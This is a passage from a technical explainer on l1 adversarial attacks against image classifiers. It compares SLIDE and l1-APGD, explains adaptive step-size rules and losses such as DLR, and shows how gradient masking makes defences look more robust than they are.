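| Trained on l∞ attacks | 34.0% | 23.6% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 59.4% | 8.0% |
| Defence with masked gradients | 28.2% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 45.4% | 41.4% |

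From left to right, the SLIDE columns correspond to k = 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The default of 0.01 worked best on eight networks, 0.03 on three and 0.001 on one. A poor choice of k can make a network look much more robust than it is. The l∞-trained network appears to have 59.4% robust accuracy at k = 0.1, compared with 14.2% at the default.

Setting k = 0.03 worked best on three networks, all trained against l1 attacks (one with l1-APGD and two by Maini and colleagues). On these networks, the default overstated robust accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 points compared with k = 0.03. An evaluator who uses only the default is therefore likely to overestimate the robustness of the defences that an l1 test is meant to assess, although a fourth network with l1 training had slightly lower robust accuracy under the default.

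l1-APGD beat the best of the five SLIDE versions on 11 of the 12 networks, by between 1.4 and 11.7 points. The exception was the defence with masked gradients, on which four of the five SLIDE versions did better than l1-APGD. The gradient-free Square Attack lowered that network's accuracy to 20.2%, so all the gradient attacks were missing adversarial examples there.

The comparison shows that no single k suits every network, but it does not measure how much l1-APGD gains from adapting k, because l1-APGD also uses the exact projection, changes its step size and begins its search with a larger budget. On eight networks the default k was already the best of the five values, so choosing another of them could not have narrowed the gap.

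The best fraction also depends on image size. For ImageNet, whose images usually have 150,528 coordinates after resizing, Croce and Hein tuned SLIDE to k = 0.001, or about 150 coordinates per step. This is close to the 2ε guide, since their budget was 60. Shirian and colleagues kept the 99th percentile for ImageNet, which selects about 1,500 coordinates, and used a budget of 20. On an undefended ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, SLIDE succeeded on 86.3% of images and l1-APGD on 89.0%. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, SLIDE did better, succeeding on 71.1% of images compared with 63.5% for l1-APGD.

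l1-APGD's success on the transformer rose to 78.8% when Shirian and colleagues stopped it from changing any coordinate by more than 32/255. The cap only removes options, so a perfect search could not have gained from it. Without the cap, l1-APGD had failed to find spread-out adversarial examples that were within its budget, so adapting k does not guarantee that an attack will change the right coordinates.

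## How the attack sets its own step size

An l1 step has two settings, the number of coordinates it changes and the step size η, which is the total amount the step moves the image before projection. Plain PGD keeps η constant, so an evaluator has to choose it before seeing how the network's loss behaves. l1-APGD adjusts both settings while it runs, using rules adapted from Auto-PGD (APGD), an earlier attack for l2 and l∞.

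### What goes wrong with a fixed step

Croce and Hein designed APGD in 2020 to correct three faults in fixed-step PGD. The most obvious fault is that the result depends heavily on the step size, and a fixed step can fail even on easy problems. Suppose the loss depends on one coordinate and has a single peak at 0.3. An attack that starts at 0 and always moves uphill by 0.2 will alternate between 0.2 and 0.4 after its first step, never getting closer than 0.1 to the peak.

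Steps can also be too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested classifiers for cybersecurity data and found PGD weaker than FGSM, an attack that uses its whole budget in a single gradient step. The cause was PGD's conventional step size of 0.01, the weakest of those tested. PGD grew stronger as the step size increased, and overtook FGSM at 0.05 and above. The paper recommends setting the step size to the budget ε divided by the number of steps, which still keeps it constant during the attack.

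Fixed-step PGD also takes the same first step whether it has 25 or 1,000 iterations left, although a longer run could explore more widely. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations. It kept rising for longer only with extremely small steps, and those runs did not end with better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

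PGD's remaining fault is that it never checks whether the loss is rising. In the one-coordinate example, it would alternate between 0.2 and 0.4 until its iterations ran out. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) keeps the fixed step for l∞ attacks but ends a run once the points start to repeat. This saves computation without weakening the attack, but it does not help the attack find a better point.

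### The original APGD

APGD keeps the basic PGD loop and adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. With s(g) as the steepest direction for the norm, each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the last move:

$$z^{(t+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(t)} + \eta\, s(g^{(t)})\big)$$

$$x^{(t+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(t)} + 0.75\,(z^{(t+1)} - x^{(t)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)})\big)$$

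The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the l2- or l∞-ball. Under l∞, an ordinary step of this size moves each coordinate with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, wherever it started. Because these early steps are so long, Croce and Hein use momentum to keep some influence from the previous step.

APGD considers halving the step size at a series of checkpoints. Let $r_j$ be the gap before checkpoint j, as a share of the whole run. The first gap is $r_1 = 0.22$, and each later gap is 0.03 shorter than the last one, down to a minimum of 0.06:

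$$r_{j+1} = \max\{0.06,\; r_j - 0.03\}$$

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink from 22 iterations to 6, so the attack explores for a long time with large steps and then refines its result more and more often. A run of 1,000 iterations has its first checkpoint at iteration 220, so it explores for longer before it can reduce the step size.

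At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

During the first 22 iterations, for example, at least 17 steps must raise the loss to satisfy the 75% test. An attack can pass that test without making overall progress if it repeatedly raises the loss for three steps and then loses the whole gain in the fourth, but the check on the best loss detects such cycles.

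After halving the step, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because smaller steps search a smaller neighbourhood and that point is the most promising place to search. If the attack halves its step at all eight checkpoints, the last iteration uses a step size of ε/128.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, and on 37 and 35 with two other losses. The comparison is demanding because an evaluator would have to run all six versions on every network to find the best one.

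APGD was only slightly stronger on average than the best single version of fixed-step PGD, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. Mean robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under that version of PGD. However, the best version of PGD varied from network to network, and the three step sizes could give very different results.

Most of the networks on which APGD lost had masked gradients, and the extreme step of 2ε worked best on those. Croce and Hein compare PGD with such large steps to an informed random search, which can succeed where the gradient poorly predicts the loss further away. On most other networks, 2ε was much worse than the smaller steps. APGD also starts at 2ε, but it shortens the step when the loss stops rising, which plausibly ends the random search too early on the networks with masked gradients.

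### The rules of l1-APGD

For l1, Croce and Hein kept the idea of adapting to progress but replaced most of the rules. Their attack doesn't use momentum. They don't say why, but a momentum term would move coordinates from the previous step again, making each update less sparse than k specifies.

A run starts with a step size of ε and an update fraction k of 0.2. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and select the kd coordinates with the largest absolute values.
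2. Move each selected coordinate by η/(kd) in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Project the result exactly onto the allowed region S.
4. If the loss is the highest so far, store the point as $x_{\text{best}}$.

The attack reviews k and η after every 4% of its iterations, rounded up to a whole number. This gives each pair of settings a few steps in which to make progress. At a review, the new update fraction depends on how many coordinates differ between the best point and the original image, a count written $\|x_{\text{best}} - x\|_0$:

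$$k_{\text{new}} = \frac{\|x_{\text{best}} - x\|_0}{1.5\, d}$$

The next steps therefore change two thirds as many coordinates as the best perturbation does, which tends to make the perturbation sparser. Once the attack has used its whole budget, the projection offsets each step by shrinking the other changes, and coordinates that the steps no longer update eventually return to their original values. The best point then has fewer changed coordinates, so the next review lowers k again. The process can reverse if the new steps reach coordinates that the perturbation had not changed before.

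The new step size depends on whether k is still falling:

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \max\{\eta/1.5,\; \epsilon/10\} & \text{if } k_{\text{new}}/k_{\text{old}} \ge 0.95 \\ \epsilon & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If k has fallen by more than 5%, the attack returns the step to its full size. Croce and Hein argue that sparser updates can reach parts of the region that denser ones could not, so the attack should explore again with large steps. If k has settled or risen, the attack reduces the step. They take a steady or rising k as a sign that the number of coordinates is about right and that the step is now too large to make progress. Without the floor of ε/10, 24 reductions in a row would shrink a step of 12 to less than 0.001.

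Whenever a review resets η to ε, the attack also continues from the best point. The original APGD instead returns to its best point when it shortens the step. In l1-APGD, a reset means that the best point has become sparser, and the new k comes from that point, so it makes sense to start the next exploration there.

The loss affects these formulas only by determining the best point. If no step since the last review has improved on the best loss, the best point and k stay the same, and the step shrinks. After the first review, the step can return to ε only if the attack has found a better point with noticeably fewer changed coordinates.

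Counting changed coordinates treats tiny and large changes alike, so small leftover changes can keep k high. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared l1-APGD with a Frank-Wolfe attack that used a norm very close to l1. The perturbations from l1-APGD were less sparse on most networks when measured by the number of changed coordinates, although another measure ranked them as sparser. The paper concludes that sparsity depends on the optimisation method as well as the norm.

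### A run with ε = 12

On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, the first step moves 614 coordinates by about 0.02 each. With 100 iterations, the first review comes after four steps. If the best point then differs from the original in 461 coordinates, the new k is 461/(1.5 × 3072), or 0.1. Because this is half the old value, the attack resets the step size to 12 and continues from its best point with 307 coordinates per step.

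The table continues this run with invented coordinate counts to show how the rules interact:

| After iteration | Coordinates changed in best point | New k | Ratio to old k | New step size | Coordinates per step | Movement of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.200 | – | 12 | 614 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 461 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 12 | 307 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 240 | 0.052 | 0.52 | 12 | 160 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 120 | 0.026 | 0.50 | 12 | 80 | 0.15 |
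| 16 | 117 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 8 | 78 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 114 | 0.025 | 0.97 | 5.33 | 76 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 90 | 0.020 | 0.79 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |

While k falls quickly, the total step size stays at 12, so each selected coordinate moves further. When k settles after iteration 12, the steps get smaller until the attack finds a sparser best point and explores again.

If k stays settled, the step size falls from 12 to 8, 5.33, 3.56, 2.37, 1.58 and finally 1.2. The last reduction would give 1.05, but the floor is 1.2. This takes six reviews, or 24 iterations of a 100-iteration run. SLIDE uses a step of 3.06 throughout.

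Each review compares k only with its previous value, so a slow decline never triggers a reset. If k fell by 4% at each of ten reviews, it would lose a third of its value while the step size kept shrinking.

With 25 iterations or fewer, the attack checks whether to change its settings after every step, and the same reduction from 12 to 1.2 takes six iterations. A short run can therefore reach small steps quickly, while a long run has more iterations to explore at each setting.

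### Starting with a larger budget

The version described so far keeps every point inside the allowed region, but Croce and Hein also built a multi-radius version that begins outside it. It runs the first 30% of its iterations with a budget of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε, always inside the pixel box. For ε = 12 and 100 iterations, that means 30 iterations at 36, 30 at 24 and 40 at 12. At each change of budget, the attack projects its result onto the smaller region and continues from there.

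They expect the highest losses on the outer faces of S, and points there are hard to reach from within S. Once the budget is used up, the attack can increase one change only by reducing others, so it may need many steps to move the budget to better coordinates. In a ball of radius 3ε, the same points lie in the interior, so the attack has budget left to try new coordinates without giving up the old ones.

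Later projections then concentrate the perturbation on fewer of these coordinates. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 coordinates by 0.7 and 40 coordinates by 0.25, for a total of 24. To reduce the total to 12, the exact projection subtracts 0.2 from every change, which leaves 0.5 and 0.05. The 20 strongly changed coordinates now account for 83% of the total, up from 58%. A few more steps can remove the rest of the weaker changes and use that budget elsewhere.

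Points found in the first two phases exceed the budget, so only the final 40% of the iterations can produce valid adversarial examples.

### Adaptive and fixed steps at equal budget

Croce and Hein also compared the attacks at 100 iterations on the l1-trained and l2-trained networks they used to test the exact projection, as described above. Single-radius l1-APGD reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy than SLIDE and the attack of Maini and colleagues, even when all three used the exact projection. Since l1-APGD had neither a better projection nor a larger starting budget in this comparison, its advantage must come from how it chooses and schedules its steps. Croce and Hein did not report runs that adapted only k or only η, so the contribution of each is unknown.

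The multi-radius version did even better. Its curves begin at iteration 60, when it enters the allowed region, and it overtook the other attacks within a few steps.

They also ran the single-radius version with budgets of 10, 25, 50 and 100 iterations. Longer runs raised the loss more slowly at the start but reached higher values by the end, as intended. With 25 iterations, l1-APGD already achieved a higher loss and lower robust accuracy on both networks than the two older attacks did with 100.

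Extra computation did not make up for SLIDE's fixed settings. Croce and Hein gave it ten random restarts of 100 iterations each on twelve CIFAR-10 networks. A single 100-iteration run of multi-radius l1-APGD still reduced robust accuracy by 0.4 to 4.6 points more than SLIDE did on 11 of them. The exception was the defence with masked gradients. On Croce and Hein's l1-trained network, the ten restarts lowered robust accuracy under SLIDE by only 0.7 points.

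The advantage grew with the budget. On the four most robust networks, Croce and Hein repeated the single-run comparison at ε = 16:

| Network | SLIDE, ε = 16 | l1-APGD, ε = 16 | Gap at ε = 12 | Gap at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with l1-APGD | 59.1% | 50.6% | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained on l1, l2 and l∞ attacks (generated noise) | 47.7% | 45.6% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Trained on l1, l2 and l∞ attacks (steepest step over all three) | 44.9% | 40.9% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
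| Trained on l1, l2 and l∞ attacks (average loss) | 45.9% | 38.9% | 3.4 | 7.0 |

l1-APGD also won on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and on ImageNet. On an l∞-trained ImageNet network with ε = 60, it left 6.3% robust accuracy and SLIDE left 11.5%.

More recent tests mostly agree. Shirian and colleagues ran SLIDE and l1-APGD for 100 steps on six undefended networks. l1-APGD had the higher success rate on five, by 2.7 to 7.6 percentage points, and the lower rate on the vision transformer. SLIDE also did slightly better on a network that Maini and colleagues had trained against several norms, with a success rate of 12.8% compared with 12.1% for l1-APGD at a budget of 4. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the step rules, because SLIDE kept its own loss function and original projection.

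Shirian and colleagues also found that a single run of l1-APGD misses adversarial examples that further runs can find. On an undefended ImageNet network, five runs with different random seeds raised the attack's success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%. On a CIFAR-10 network, five restarts raised the rate from 95.6% to 98.1%. Adapting the step size makes each run stronger, but the result still depends on where the run starts.

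### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call l1-APGD parameter-free, meaning the user does not have to tune it for each network. The attack still contains many constants, which they fixed in advance: the initial k of 0.2, the 4% review interval, the two factors of 1.5, the 0.95 threshold, the first step of ε, the floor of ε/10, and the sizes and lengths of the three phases. The user still chooses the loss, the number of iterations and the number of restarts.

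Fixed constants make scores easier to compare and keep evaluators from making a defence look strong by choosing poor attack settings. They also carry over to other image sizes and budgets, because each is set relative to ε, d or the number of iterations. SLIDE needed a new value of k for ImageNet, but l1-APGD kept its starting value of 0.2, which is about 30,000 coordinates per step on ImageNet.

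The constants are not optimal for every purpose. Croce and Hein started k at 0.05 instead of 0.2 when they used l1-APGD for adversarial training with only ten steps. A run that short has little time to reduce k from the higher value.

Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the checkpoint constants matter in the original APGD. They called 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 "magic numbers" and used Optuna, a program that searches for good parameter values, to replace them with 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. For 100 iterations, the new values put the checkpoints at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the attack keeps its first step size almost twice as long.

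They tested the new constants on five l∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks with two loss functions, using their own attack, ReACG, which shares APGD's halving rules. The new constants lowered robust accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.21 percentage points, so the schedule seems to tolerate quite different constants. This is only indirect evidence about l1-APGD, which uses other rules and also has to control k.

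Changing the direction of the steps had a larger effect. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) introduced ACG, which keeps APGD's step-size rule but combines each new gradient with the previous search direction, using a weight that depends on how the gradient has changed. When Yamamura and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks, ACG left robust accuracy 0.36 to 0.70 points lower than APGD did with one loss function and 0.92 to 1.30 points lower with the other. ReACG, which modifies both the direction and the checkpoints, lowered robust accuracy by another 0.10 to 0.44 points across the two loss functions. APGD remained the strongest of the three on some CIFAR networks.

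*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that taking the sign of the gradient amounts to setting the step size from the current gradient alone, which can prevent convergence even on convex problems. Its attack instead scales each coordinate's step using the gradients accumulated over earlier steps, as the optimiser AdaGrad does, and adds momentum. Different coordinates can then have different step sizes, whereas l1-APGD moves all the selected coordinates by the same amount before projection.

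## Gradient masking, and how it differs from robustness

Every gradient attack described so far, with fixed or adaptive steps, relies on the gradient to show which changes to the image will raise the loss. On some networks the gradient does not show this, so these attacks miss adversarial examples within the budget and the network looks more robust than it is.

### What counts as masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say that a defence causes gradient masking if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. Whether a gradient is useful depends partly on how far an attack moves before it computes the next one. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) describe masking as a failure of the linear approximation that attacks use to compute their steps.

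In one experiment, researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from FGSM, the single-step attack. After 4,000 training iterations, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts at an l∞ budget of 8/255. After 60,000 iterations, PGD raised it far more because the loss surface had become sharply curved near the images. The gradients were no longer reliable for an attack that used its whole budget in one step, but an attack that took short steps could still use them.

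Masking also depends on the loss function and the threat model. The same network can have gradients that are useful for one loss but not another, or under l∞ but not l1.

When an attack fails on an image, there are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Adversarial example within the budget? | What would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The network is robust on this image | No | Nothing |
| The attack is badly tuned | Yes | A better step size, update fraction or projection, or more iterations |
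| The gradients are masked | Yes | Another loss, a better estimate of the slope, or a search without gradients |

Bad tuning can look like masking. For example, an l∞-trained network with informative gradients seemed far more robust to SLIDE than it was, only because the update fraction was poor. On a masked network, better settings may help somewhat, but they do not remove the cause of the failure.

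### Which premise masking breaks

Evaluators often reason that a model must be robust because the best gradient attack failed on it. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. If the allowed region contains an adversarial example, a high value of the loss identifies it.
2. The gradients at the points the attack visits lead towards such high values.
3. The attack follows those gradients well, with suitable steps and enough iterations.
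4. The attack found no adversarial example.

It follows that the region contains no adversarial example only if all four premises hold. Masking breaks premise 2, and bad tuning breaks premise 3. Premise 1 fails when the loss is a poor measure of success. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found this fault in many evaluations, where even a perfect optimiser could have maximised the chosen loss without finding an adversarial example.

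Premise 2 can fail because an algorithm that follows gradients may not use them well, even though an attacker who can compute gradients has more information than one who sees only outputs. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended network whose logits are rounded to very fine steps. The gradient is then zero or undefined everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack has nothing to follow. The rounding does not make the network more robust, and an attacker can still estimate the slope by changing the image slightly and comparing the logits.

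### Obfuscated gradients and their three kinds

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for a narrower case, in which the design of a defence necessarily causes masking. They contrast it with networks that learn during training to make their gradients misleading. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps this distinction, but many papers use the two terms interchangeably. There are three kinds:

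- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defence includes a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one computation to the next, because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, often because the defence runs a long chain of computations.

Thermometer encoding, for example, shatters gradients by replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As the pixel value rises, each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one point and is flat everywhere else. Athalye and colleagues computed the network's output normally but replaced each jump with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Against defences that randomise the input, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also approximated the gradient of the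 long computation in PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classifying it.

| Defence | Kind | Accuracy under its designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

All three tests used an l∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They broke six of these completely and one partly. None of the nine tests used the l1 norm, so the study doesn't measure how common obfuscated gradients are among l1 defences.

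Masking can also spoil adversarial training. A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. With the encoding, the attack used in training was too weak to teach the network to resist a stronger one.

### When the logits are too large

The simplest case of masking needs no unusual network, only large logits. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the network assigns to class i:

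$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image adds up the gradients of the logits, each multiplied by the rate at which that logit changes the loss. The rate is $p_i$ for a wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the correct one. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $p_y - 1$ is minus the total probability of the wrong classes, so the gradient becomes

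$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Each term in brackets is the direction that raises a wrong class relative to the correct one, which is what an attack needs. But each term is weighted by the probability of that wrong class, so if the network is almost certain of the correct class, every weight is close to zero.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant α > 0 preserves their order, so the classifier makes the same decision on every possible image. The probabilities, however, change a great deal. For a correctly classified image, the new probability of a wrong class i is at most

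$$e^{-\alpha (z_y - z_i)}$$

which shrinks exponentially as α grows.

Small gradients harm these attacks mainly through rounding. An l∞ step uses only the signs of the gradient entries, and an l1 step uses their signs and the order of their magnitudes, so neither depends on the gradient's overall size. For example, if the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the second class has a probability of 0.11. If all three logits are ten times larger, its probability is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. In the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, the correct class's probability $p_y$ then rounds to exactly 1, and the term for that class drops out of the gradient. If the logits are a hundred times larger, the second class's probability is about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

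Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). They ran 100 iterations of l∞ PGD on 1,000 images with a budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the attack work and substantially lowered the measured robust accuracy. The division changed only how useful the gradients were, not the network's true robustness, because all four versions make identical decisions.

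### Losses that do not depend on confidence

An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a loss that leaves out the probabilities. The margin loss, also called the Carlini-Wagner or CW loss, compares the correct logit with the largest wrong one:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The gradient of the margin loss is $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$ for the strongest wrong class i, with no probability factor. The margin loss also measures success more directly than cross-entropy, because it is positive exactly when a wrong class has the largest logit. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. With ten classes, a correctly classified image can have a cross-entropy loss as high as 2.30 (the logarithm of 10), and a misclassified one can have a loss as low as 0.69 (the logarithm of 2).

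The margin loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradients as well. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by another difference between logits. With $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ listing the classes from the largest logit to the smallest,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x,y)}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

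Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to all of them changes neither. The three losses behave very differently on the example above:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 30, 10, 0 | about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | −20 | −0.67 |
| 300, 100, 0 | about $10^{-87}$ | −200 | −0.67 |

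The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive when the decision is wrong. Because of the denominator, the loss is higher at points where the second class is close to the first and well above the third, which steers the attack towards changing the decision.

An attack can also aim for a particular wrong class t. Simply replacing the largest wrong logit with $z_t$ would cause a new problem. If t had the third-largest logit, the numerator would be exactly the negative of the denominator, and the loss would stay at −1 with a gradient of zero. The targeted DLR loss avoids this by averaging two logits in the denominator:

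$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

On the 43 l∞-trained networks described earlier, mean robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.46% with the margin loss, and 48.53% with the DLR loss. The margin loss was close to DLR on average, but it was 21% worse on one network and never more than 5% better. The choice of loss made little difference on networks trained for l2 robustness.

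The choice of loss also mattered little in Croce and Hein's l1 tests. They ran l1-APGD five times with cross-entropy and five times with targeted DLR on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, and the two results never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. The twelve included the defence with masked gradients from the earlier comparisons, for which the results were 32.2% and 33.4%. Its masking has another cause, which changing the loss cannot remove.

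### A network designed to have useless gradients

That network uses a defence that Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. Where a standard layer sets only negative values to zero, a k-winners-take-all layer sets all but its k largest values to zero. (This k is unrelated to the update fraction.) The designers chose this rule because it makes the network's output jump at closely spaced points, which they hoped would leave gradient attacks without useful gradients to follow.

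Suppose a layer has two outputs, 1.001 and 1.000, and keeps only the larger. The next layer multiplies the first output by 5 and the second by −5, so the result is 5.005. If a tiny change to the image lowers the first output by 0.002, the layer keeps the second output instead, and the result falls to −5. The gradient at the original image implies a fall of 0.01, because it is accurate only while the first output is larger.

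Xiao and colleagues proved that, when weights are drawn at random, smaller changes to the input are enough to change the set of winners in wider layers. They argue that training still works because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the input does.

In their own l∞ tests at a budget of 0.031, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 50.7% accuracy with the new layers and 43.6% with standard ones. They also checked for masking by building adversarial examples on other networks and testing them on the defended one. These transfer attacks were weaker than the gradient attacks, but that is little evidence against masking, because transfer attacks are often weak against any network. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they could hardly have disproved a claim of about 50% accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020)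 adds that the original tests left out attackers who can query the defended network itself.

Croce and Hein later attacked a k-winners-take-all network, trained for l∞ robustness, under l1 with ε = 12. The network classified 79.4% of unaltered images correctly. The table below gives its robust accuracy on 1,000 images. FAB, ALMA, B&B and EAD are gradient attacks that search for the smallest change that alters the decision. The Pointwise Attack and Square Attack don't use gradients.

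| Attack | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| ALMA | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| B&B | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| EAD | 44.9% | 34.4% |
| l1-APGD | 41.4% | 27.2% |
| Pointwise Attack | 36.2% | – |
| SLIDE | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Square Attack | 20.2% | – |
| l1-AutoAttack (ensemble) | – | 16.9% |

An evaluator who ran only FAB would have concluded that the defence lost almost no accuracy under attack. The Square Attack is normally weaker than l1-APGD, but here it was stronger by 21 points.

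An adaptive step size did not overcome the masking, and SLIDE's fixed step did better. Croce and Hein do not explain why, but the gradients may be nearly useless here, since ten restarts lowered the score under SLIDE by 10.8 points, compared with 0.7 points on their l1-trained network. If so, each step is close to a random guess, and success depends on how many valid points an attack tries. SLIDE runs all 100 iterations inside the allowed region, whereas this version of l1-APGD starts with larger budgets and runs only its last 40 there. l1-APGD also bases its later steps on the best point so far, which may have been found by luck.

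The ensemble left robust accuracy at 16.9%, 3.3 points lower than the Square Attack alone, so the gradient attacks did break some images that the Square Attack missed.

Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for this defence. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate wildly, with adversarial examples turning up seemingly by chance. They then plotted the difference between the two leading logits along a random direction. It stayed roughly constant, jumped, and levelled off again, all within a change of 0.1% to the image. The gradient accurately described each flat stretch but not the jumps between them.

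They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations for every step. Their text describes a black-box attack based on finite differences, which measure the slope by comparing losses at separate points, but their printed formula averages gradients. The difference matters, because an average of gradients still leaves out the jumps. With M perturbations in pairs of opposite sign, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a finite-difference estimate is

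$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j \,\big[ L(x + \delta_j) - L(x - \delta_j) \big]$$

If the loss is higher at $x + \delta_j$ than at $x - \delta_j$, the estimate moves towards $\delta_j$, whether the loss rose smoothly or in jumps. At 100 steps, the attack needs two million perturbations per image, compared with 5,000 queries for the Square Attack.

It lowered accuracy to 0% on a normally trained network and to 0.16% on an adversarially trained one. An adversarially trained network with standard layers had kept 43.6% under the designers' attacks, so the defence had made adversarial training worse. These tests used a different network from Croce and Hein's and an l∞ budget of 8/255, so they do not measure l1 robustness, but they suggest that 16.9% is still well above the true l1 robustness of this kind of defence.

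### Masking that no one designed

Training can produce masking even in an ordinary network. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against gradient attacks with perturbations of up to 0.3 in l∞, 10 in l1 and 2 in l2. They trained some networks against one kind of attack and others against all three, using either the worst example or the average over all of them. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images. The Pointwise and Boundary attacks use only the network's decisions, and the last column gives the share of images classified correctly under all eight attacks in the study.

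| Trained on | l∞: PGD | l1: SLIDE | l1: Pointwise | l2: PGD | l2: Boundary | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 91.1% | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 6.8% |
| l1 | 0.0% | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 0.4% | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% | 0.4% |
| All three (worst) | 71.7% | 72.1% | 69.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% | 52.4% |
| All three (average) | 76.7% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 77.7% | 64.6% | 49.9% |

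Under l1 attacks, the l∞-trained network kept 66.9% accuracy against SLIDE, which is gradient-based, but only 15.0% against the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. Under l∞ attacks, the gradient-based attack was stronger, as is usual. Accuracy was 91.1% against PGD and 98.5% against a gradient-free attack. The network's gradients were therefore useful for l∞ attacks but masked for l1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the cause to the first layer, which had learned to ignore small pixel values. Its strongest filters compute

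$$\max\{0,\; \alpha (x_i - 0.3)\}$$

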